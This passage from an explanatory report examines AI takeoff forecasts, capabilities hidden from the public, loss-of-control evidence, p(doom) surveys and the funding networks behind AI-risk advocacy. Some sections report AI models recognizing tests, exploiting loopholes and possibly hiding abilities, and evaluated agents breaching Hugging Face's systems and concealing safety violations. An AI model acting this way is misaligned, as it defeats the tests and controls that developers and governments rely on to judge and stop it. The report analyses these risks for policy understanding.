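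They used several methods to estimate from the 1.7 speed-up when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Their full model, restricted to runs that match that speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Workers' own reports of how much AI helps them give the latest date, mid-2028.

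The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods depend on figures from Anthropic. If AI accounted for half of the acceleration rather than 80%, it would have sped up progress by a factor of less than 1.5. And when an observation has less than a 4% chance under a model, the error may be in the observation rather than the model. Still, the group has published its misses and moved its dates in both directions, which is more than most forecasters do. Its forecast is worth taking seriously as a warning that the fast case is possible, but one year of one company's index can't establish when it will happen.

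### Hidden from whom?

People who talk about a hidden superintelligence may mean that a company has stronger models than it releases, that a government is running a secret program, or that a model is hiding its abilities from its own developers. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

AI companies have stronger models than they release, because they test new models before selling them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it to the public. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that developers will be the first to use the most advanced systems, inside their own companies. A developer might prefer to keep such a system to itself, since a model that speeds up research is most valuable when competitors don't have it. An intelligence explosion could then begin inside the company without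 outsiders detecting it.

Safety testing does not yet account for this possibility. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares the usual pre-release tests to car crash tests, which make sense when the main danger is to the customer. An AI system that can act on its own could do damage before it is released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate their own research, with limited outside oversight.

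In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government issued its own statement on December 2, a few days before the companies did. The episode is good evidence that important abilities can exist in private, and that the public may learn of them only when somebody chooses to announce them. It is not evidence of a secret superintelligence.

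Companies can also keep the speed of their research private. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described AI as speeding up research significantly, but by less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date. Such a delay would hardly matter in a slow takeoff, but by the fifth doubling in the faster case above, the software would have more than doubled in that time.

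There is much less evidence of secret government programs. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that advanced Nvidia chips, which the United States had not approved for export to China, had turned up in at least two Chinese data centers. The report shows that restricted hardware can cross a border and that journalists can find it afterwards, but not that a government was using the chips to build superintelligence. A government could steal a model instead of building one, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman researcher.

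The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed largely out of the newspapers, but Soviet spies knew about it. A secret AI program might likewise surprise voters and most legislators but not rival intelligence agencies.

### Models that hide their abilities

A model that hides its abilities needs the same situational awareness as one that hides its goals. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognize tests more often and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". This is a serious problem for any government that relies on these tests.

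A model that can recognize a test is still far from being a hidden superintelligence. It may behave better during the test without being any more capable than it appears. To hide a large leap in capability, it would have to underperform consistently, including during training, which favors behavior that scores well.

The idea that superintelligence could arrive unseen is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it will arrive quickly. The expected speed comes from AI doing AI research, and researchers would notice if they were suddenly getting ten times as much done. A model could more easily hide a skill that nobody asks it to use, such as manipulating people, or what it would do if it had more freedom. Developers might therefore know that they had built an extraordinarily capable system and still be wrong about whether it was safe.

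### What would give a leap away

A superintelligence would probably need enormous data centers, which are hard to hide because they take years to build, use as much electricity as a city, and have drawn hundreds of billions of dollars in announced investment. But a data center looks much the same from outside whatever its computers are doing. If software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, it could happen unnoticed in buildings that everyone already knows about. If Tadepalli is right that experiments need ever more chips, a leap would be slower and easier to see.

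Employees are another source of information. They change jobs, talk to friends and sometimes resign in public, as Coxon did, and more than 1,100 of them signed the July letter about pacing. It is hard to imagine all of them keeping quiet about a superintelligence for years, but three months would be easier, especially if only a small team understood what it had. Coxon's posts also revealed more about his colleagues' fears than about any unreleased model.

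Outside testing also makes a complete surprise less likely. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models before release, and METR's access to Anthropic went well beyond that, though Anthropic decided what METR could publish and did not give it unrestricted access to unreleased models. A leap to superintelligence therefore seems unlikely to go undetected for years. It is much more plausible that a few hundred insiders and some officials would know about it for several months before legislators and the public did, and on the faster forecasts, those months could be critical.

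### How close present systems are to loss of control

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet cause loss of control. At the time, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from August 2026, repeats the judgment but cites the February report for it, so it is not an independent assessment.

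AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, examined the incident. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Bengio named three conditions that together could cause loss of control: an AI has a misaligned goal, it can act on that goal, and nothing around it prevents this. He said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

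This seems to reverse the February finding, partly because the definitions differ. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Singapore document also requires that they have no clear path to regaining control, and in this case people did stop the agents. The panel's immediate lesson is that somebody neglected basic cybersecurity practices, though it does not say who. It is more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal doing so. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not consider the successful response an assurance that people could stop a more capable system.

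*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, rates the case for loss of control from current and near-term models as weak. It says this rating reflects the immaturity of the tests, not a finding that the risk is low. Better tests would help only if models behave the same way during testing as they do elsewhere.

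## What counts as holding a premise, and how it can be measured

Politicians and chief executives may not say in public what they believe about existential risk from AI. A leader may give a speech about extinction without believing the risk is real, or worry about it a great deal without ever mentioning it.

### Five levels

A leader can hold each premise at any of these levels:

1. Private belief: the leader thinks the premise is true, or likely enough to worry about.
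2. Planning: the leader assumes it when drawing up budgets, timetables or emergency plans.
3. Public statement: the leader asserts it in a speech, interview or article.
4. Signature: the leader adds their name to a text that someone else wrote.
5. Costly action: the leader gives up money, votes, allies or a competitive lead because of it.

A leader can reach a later level without reaching the earlier ones. Finance ministries plan for recessions they consider unlikely, and people sign statements they only half believe. An act is good evidence of belief when believers are much more likely to do it than everyone else.

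Counting signatures on a warning tends to overstate how many legislators believe that AI could cause extinction, while counting those who make a sacrifice to act on the risk tends to understate it. Suppose 25 of 100 legislators hold this belief, and 80% of the believers and 40% of the others would sign a warning if a campaigner asked. The warning would get 50 signatures, 20 of them from believers. Now suppose that backing a certain bill would cost a legislator donations, so only 20% of the believers and 2% of the others would do it. About three-quarters of the bill's supporters would be believers, but only six or seven legislators would support it, and 20 of the 25 believers would not.

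Campaigners have to make the same judgment. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) says British parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that an idea is stupid. Her campaign group, ControlAI, therefore pays more attention to whether they sign its statement or introduce the group to colleagues than to what they say.

Some signatures carry much more political risk than others. In *How Effective Is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach*, lgonza and a co-author, who disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI, place early day motions at the low-risk end, since an MP who signs one is more or less adding a name to a list. A climate campaign once got 412 MPs to sign one. Publicly backing a specific law is riskier because it can damage a career. But even sponsoring a bill can carry little risk. ControlAI drafted a bill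 against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

### Three hard cases

A minister who reads out a speech written by a campaign group has made a public statement, but the wording is better evidence of the group's beliefs than of the minister's. It can be hard to know how much help a speaker had. Hansard (2026), the record of the British Parliament, shows Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opening a debate on a superintelligence moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its support. His thanks don't show that the group wrote his speech, or that he doubted any of it. Better evidence of his beliefs would be how he answers a hostile question, or whether he still raises the subject after the group has stopped asking him to.

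A chief executive who signs a warning and keeps building is harder to interpret. Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement and still runs Google DeepMind. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a peer in the same Lords debate reported him as saying he would back a pause if other developers joined. If he thinks stopping alone would hand the lead to someone less careful, he can believe the warning and keep building. But a chief executive who didn't believe it would also keep building, so continuing to build doesn't show whether he believes it. A better test is whether he supports rules that would also bind his competitors, since those would remove the obstacle he names.

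An official who prepares for AGI but dismisses extinction holds the arrival premise at the planning level and rejects the catastrophe premise. Averaging the two into "moderately concerned" would be a mistake.

The premises that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appears to hold depend on which speech one reads. In her *2023 State of the Union Address*, she repeated the extinction statement. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* criticizes her for praising the American companies' voluntary rules seconds later and pushing within months to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. In May 2025 she told a budget conference that the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year", so the next budget would have to respond fast. In that passage, quoted in the Lifeboat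 Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*, she uses the arrival premise for planning and does not mention extinction.

More than 70 scientists asked the European Commission President to retract her AI forecast, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* reports that their letter said the Commission had relied on remarks by technology executives, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. If so, she adopted her belief from them. A belief adopted from others can still influence budgets, but treating her and these three executives as four independent opinions would count some of the same evidence twice.

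### What a p(doom) figure measures

When an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom) in 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. He didn't say whether "badly" meant extinction, or give a timeframe. The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed outcome, so he was probably conveying how seriously he takes the risk rather than reporting a careful forecast.

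Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates are much more precise, so he doesn't have a single p(doom). *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* includes a 22% chance of an AI takeover, which overlaps only partly with his 20% chance that most humans die. He expects most people to survive half of the takeovers, so takeovers account for 11 of the 20 points. He attributes the other 9 to other causes, such as a more destructive war. A journalist could accurately quote him at 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcome the article was about.

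Surveys of experts have the same problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

| Estimate | Who gave it | Outcome | Time span |
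|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| 22% | Christiano, 2023 | AI takes over | None given |
| 20% | Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die, through a takeover or otherwise | Within ten years of AI that makes human labor obsolete |
| 5% (median) | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given |
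| 10% (median) | 661 other AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people can't control advanced AI | None given |
| At least 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk | Delphi experts, 2026 | Catastrophic harm, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years |

The Delphi figure is less alarming than its five-year window makes it sound, because a single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. Even a disaster that killed ten million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) consider a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050, but those forecasters may still think extinction very unlikely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of national-security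 professionals that measures something different again, the risk of catastrophe compared with the risk respondents would tolerate.

The two groups of AI researchers also gave inconsistent answers. Failing to control AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the broader one. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions to researchers at random, so no individual contradicted themselves, but describing a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A third group considered only the next 100 years and also gave a median of 5%. The choice of average matters too, since the mean answer to the broadest question was 16%, about three times the median.

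Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* advises caution in comparing the estimates directly. It groups people by whether they think outside controls can contain AI, which is closer to what a policymaker needs to know.

### Dietterich's objection

Grace and colleagues invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take their survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully before choosing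 a number. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. Her organization, AI Impacts, has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and counts existential risks among its priorities. Some researchers suspected that this funding had influenced the questions. Grace answered that she had also written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to the idea of AI driving humanity extinct.

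Dietterich is right about the assumption, but it doesn't explain the results. On the question that included it, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. On the three questions specifically about extinction, which did not include it, between 41% and 51% gave extinction at least a 10% chance.

His broader complaint, that asking about extinction suggests it, is harder to answer. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how they were asked. Estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Without such examples, 5% may just be what people write when they mean "small". Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers' answers would change that much, because those who had thought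 more about AI risk gave higher numbers. But people who are already worried are also likely to think about it more.

Wording affects the arrival premise too. The researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. AI progress since 2023 has made both forecasts look outdated, but the 69-year gap still shows how little one should rely on a single wording.

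Survey results also depend on who answers. Only 15% of the researchers who received the invitation responded. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation's description of the topic vague, offered $50, and found no sign of a large response bias. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, suspects that senior people with full inboxes are underrepresented. When Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller invited the field's 100 most cited people to take an earlier survey, they warned that the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody answered, including those who found the exercise "futile or misguided" (the invitation is reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). Dietterich's refusal illustrates the problem. If critics decline because they think the questions are alarmist, the survey will overstate how alarmed the field is.

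Selection effects can be much stronger than this. The *Survey of AI Safety Leaders on X-Risk, AGI Timelines* surveyed people attending a summit on existential security. One commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have little reason to become AI safety leaders.

### One sentence, three groups

Pollsters can also ask whether people agree with a statement, which is easier for respondents than choosing a probability. Several groups have used the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk word for word.

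In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with it, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. The institute advocates AI regulation, but the polling company YouGov conducted the survey of 1,001 voters. In April 2024, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed, according to *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). In March 2026, 93% of respondents at a public talk at Harvard agreed before the talk and 96% after it.

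These numbers don't show a trend, because they come from two different groups. The undergraduates were 273 students who chose to answer a survey about AI and passed a reading check. Computer science students were overrepresented, and those who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree, so a representative sample might have agreed even less. Only four of the 89 people in the 2026 audience were undergraduates.

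The survey offered a neutral answer, so not all of the other 60% of undergraduates disagreed. In Britain, Public First's *AI Safety* found that 48% of the public agreed with much the same statement and 12% disagreed. A headline could report that a minority agreed, or that those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by four to one.

The usual flaw in agree-or-disagree questions is that respondents can agree without giving up another priority. Many will also accept a reasonable-sounding statement that famous scientists have signed. In a review of American polls, AI Impacts found that most people agreed with one such statement, which puts AI risk alongside nuclear war and pandemics, but fewer than 1% named AI as the most important political issue. When pollsters listed specific threats, people worried more about nuclear war and pandemics than about AI.

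The 2026 figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). At the event, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after.

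Besides the agree-or-disagree statement, the survey included Grace and colleagues' broadest extinction question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which was a move of one range among the seven that respondents could choose from. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the topic, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

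The study is decent evidence that an hour of argument can change what newcomers say. It doesn't show that the change lasted, because nobody surveyed them again. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors. Similarly, when campaigners brief politicians and then ask for a signature, the signature may reflect a lasting change of mind or only a temporary one.

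### Signatures, speeches, votes and money

Counting signatures on an open letter measures belief in its premises only if the signers agree with the text. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers of the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause, got 37 responses and interviewed 21 of the signers. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer hadn't read all of it. They signed mostly because they wanted developers, regulators or the public to take more care. The sample is small, and people with doubts may have been more willing to explain themselves, but it is enough to show that signing a text doesn't imply believing every premise in it. Signature counts also leave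 out believers who weren't asked to sign or whose employers would object.

Researchers can instead code public statements, which means sorting them into categories such as "mentions loss of control". People can carefully code a few hundred speeches, while a language model can code everything a legislature publishes, as one study of the US Congress has done. Both can mistake a quotation for an endorsement, or a speechwriter's phrase for the speaker's conviction. Human coders tend to make scattered mistakes, but a model may repeat the same one thousands of times, so researchers need to check a sample by hand. Coding statements also can't show why a legislator says nothing about superintelligence. The legislator may reject the premises, may never have heard of them, or may believe them but expect ridicule from voters.

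Votes and spending are harder to fake, but people can have many motives for them. In March 2026, British MPs proposed giving ministers the power to shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. An MP could support this because they fear superintelligence, or because they fear an ordinary cyberattack will take down the power grid. Party discipline also influences votes, and most proposals are never voted on. Companies' safety budgets are similarly ambiguous, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more reliable and easier to sell. Spending beyond what customers and regulators would demand is more revealing, but outsiders can rarely see it.

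## The communities that hold the premises and their routes to power

The people most likely to hold all five premises belong to a few communities that have developed together since about 2000 and share websites, donors and employers. Their members move easily between writing about superintelligence, funding research on it and trying to build it.

### Who they are

The rationalists were the first of these communities. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a web forum about how to reason well. Many of its readers joined for the advice on reasoning and later began to argue about AI.

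Effective altruism took shape soon afterwards around two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Many effective altruists give mainly to global health. Others became longtermists, who think preventing existential risks should take priority over short-term causes (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

AI safety has since become a profession, with nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety, government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and teams inside the frontier companies. Much of the field developed outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that this freed it from academia's problems but may also have left it without some of academia's strengths.

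Some people have worked at more than one of these organizations. Joseph Carlsmith wrote his six-step argument at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy before joining METR, which grew out of an organization that Paul Christiano founded. Evan Hubinger was at MIRI before he led alignment science at Anthropic. When a grantmaker, an outside evaluator and a company scientist give similar warnings, they may have reached them independently or learned them from one another.

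The communities that hold these premises disagree about what to do. MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, while Anthropic is trying to build very advanced AI more carefully than its rivals. Campaigners for a pause tend to see Anthropic as part of the problem.

### What leaders of the field believe

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees before the event how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 people who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the lowest answer was 5%. Nine people answered 70% or more. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause the same outcome within 100 years, the median was 5%, equal to the lowest answer from the summit.

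That 25% includes outcomes other than extinction. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

On the arrival premise, the median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. That definition includes physical jobs, and several respondents would have given earlier dates for computer work alone.

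The respondents' priorities extend beyond misaligned AI. Asked where the community should put more resources, 73% chose scenarios in which people use AI to seize power, such as a permanent dictatorship. On average, respondents leaned very slightly towards spending less on takeovers by misaligned AI, perhaps because so much of the field already works on them. Only 15% named technical safety research among the areas most in need of significantly more money. Advocacy and government policy ranked near the top, so these respondents want a larger part in politics.

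The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit and invites people it regards as leaders on existential risk. One critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking in the field. He objected that the organizers had invited people who broadly agreed with one another, given them memos by central figures to read, polled them, and then reported that the field's leaders agreed. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Even if so, that doesn't answer the complaint about the invitations. The survey is good evidence of what an influential circle believes, but very little evidence of what anyone else believes.

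### What wider groups believe

The groups in this table answered different questions, so the last column is not a ranking.

| Who answered | Selection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Summit guests who agreed to publication | Median 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Authors at six leading venues; 15% of those contacted took the survey | Median 5% for AI causing the same outcome within 100 years |
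| 111 AI experts, 2025 | Mostly authors at one large conference; 10% responded | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% say people overstate those risks |
| 272 specialists in AI risk, 2025 | Invitations, referrals and volunteers | Mean of about 17% for catastrophic harm from misaligned AI within five years |
| More than 4,000 AI researchers, published 2026 | A list that the survey's authors compiled; 4% responded | 3% name existential risk as their greatest worry |

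Grace and colleagues ran their survey in 2023, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in October 2025. Besides extinction risk, it covered other premises, including the intelligence explosion, and the median researcher gave the argument for one about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of reaching human level, and 60% within thirty years. These answers had hardly changed since 2016, even though ChatGPT came out in between.

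Their answers on the control premise were similar. After reading a short version of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will do what people ask for instead of what they want, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. A majority thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on now.

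Experts may disagree about existential risk because they have different views of what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future systems won't have goals of their own and that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. The other group sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

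The two clusters also know different things. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence (the idea that most goals make power useful) or knew only the name. The least concerned people were the least familiar with such ideas, while the most concerned knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Field concludes that the AI safety community should explain its concepts better. That might help, but low concern could also cause the unfamiliarity, since someone who finds the idea silly has little reason to learn its vocabulary.

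Field's sample is small, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers. Most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to. His figures still show that people can agree with a general statement of concern while thinking the risks are overstated. In his survey, 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both.

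*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT-led study of 272 experts, reports the most alarming estimates outside the safety community. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, and people who specialize in a danger may be unusually worried about it. The study's low threshold for catastrophe, one million deaths, matters even more. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, they most often chose weapons and cyberattacks, followed by the concentration of power.

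For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, to find out whether a few powerful voices had distorted the public debate. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). That headline overstates the result, because a researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity could easily worry more about something that is already happening.

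AI Impacts' *FAQ* criticizes the survey for its 4% response rate and for excluding about 20% of completed responses. AI Impacts runs the competing survey, so it isn't neutral, but such a low response rate is a real weakness. Still, if the risk were commonly researchers' greatest worry, the sample would have to be very unrepresentative for only 3% to mention it. Many researchers outside the safety community seem to think the risk is real, but few rank it as their top concern.

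### How the ideas helped found three companies

The premises influenced the AI industry before they influenced governments. Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organized, and Thiel became an early backer. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, was another early backer and had become interested in AI risk by reading Yudkowsky's essays.

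Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who had both praised Bostrom's book, founded OpenAI with several others in 2015, partly to keep Google from controlling AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

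Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its $124 million first funding round. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. The next year, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's biggest donors until the exchange collapsed and a jury convicted him of fraud. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, has since joined Anthropic.

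People who feared superintelligence repeatedly funded companies that were trying to build very advanced AI. They reasoned that someone would build it anyway, and that it should be someone careful. Each new company also gave the others another competitor to worry about.

### Funded staff in Washington

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, also funded expertise in government. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In 2022 it began a fellowship that placed people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It publicly named the 15 fellows in the first class, who worked on biosecurity as well as AI. The fellowship then became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

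A Politico report made the program controversial in October 2023. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), an article in Fortune, describes the report. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into AI regulation with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy to work on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat proposing licenses for AI companies, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees helping to write AI rules.

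This is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Critics told Politico that it was still a conflict of interest, and feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies now. Lazzaro calls the influence covert, although Open Philanthropy published the names of its first fellows.

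Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered the critics a month later in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy. He said Open Philanthropy had always been hands-off, and that Horizon takes no positions on policy and turns down donors who want particular policies in return. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then talk to possible hosts until both sides agree to a match. Most earned a base salary of $105,000, far less than an AI company would pay. Zwetsloot had worked briefly for OpenAI, and he said some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them.

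His answer addresses whether Horizon instructs its fellows, but not who applies, and a program that began inside Open Philanthropy is likely to attract people who share some of its concerns. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon does not screen applicants for ideology and that some fellows have published essays attacking the apocalyptic arguments. It counts nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

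The Examiner's best example of possible influence is Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chip companies serve American customers before foreign ones. His office didn't say whether the fellow had helped. The bill has little to do with extinction. Effective altruists often support limits on chip exports to China, but so do national-security hawks with no interest in misaligned AI, so a senator could accept a fellow's policy without holding any of the five premises.

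Think tanks offered access to the executive branch. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, was running the RAND Corporation by 2023, when the Biden administration was preparing new AI rules. That October, he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed export controls and an upcoming White House executive action. His claim is specific, though he had a reason to emphasize RAND's influence in front of his staff.

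These programs have outlasted the administration that first used them. Tax filings show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The largest was $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2026 Horizon started another fellowship to move AI security experts into federal offices quickly, which it announced in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

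### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, took the criticism much further in November 2025. He said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex", financed by billionaire effective altruists, had produced Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg traces the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict AI regulation or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt calculates that a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, has put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. She considers the movement top-down, although it looks grassroots.

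Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors matter a great deal. If Moskovitz stopped giving, much of the field would need other funding. But her map groups university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs together, and organizations that use the same language don't necessarily coordinate. Her total also includes technical research that companies would want, some of it done at OpenAI and Anthropic.

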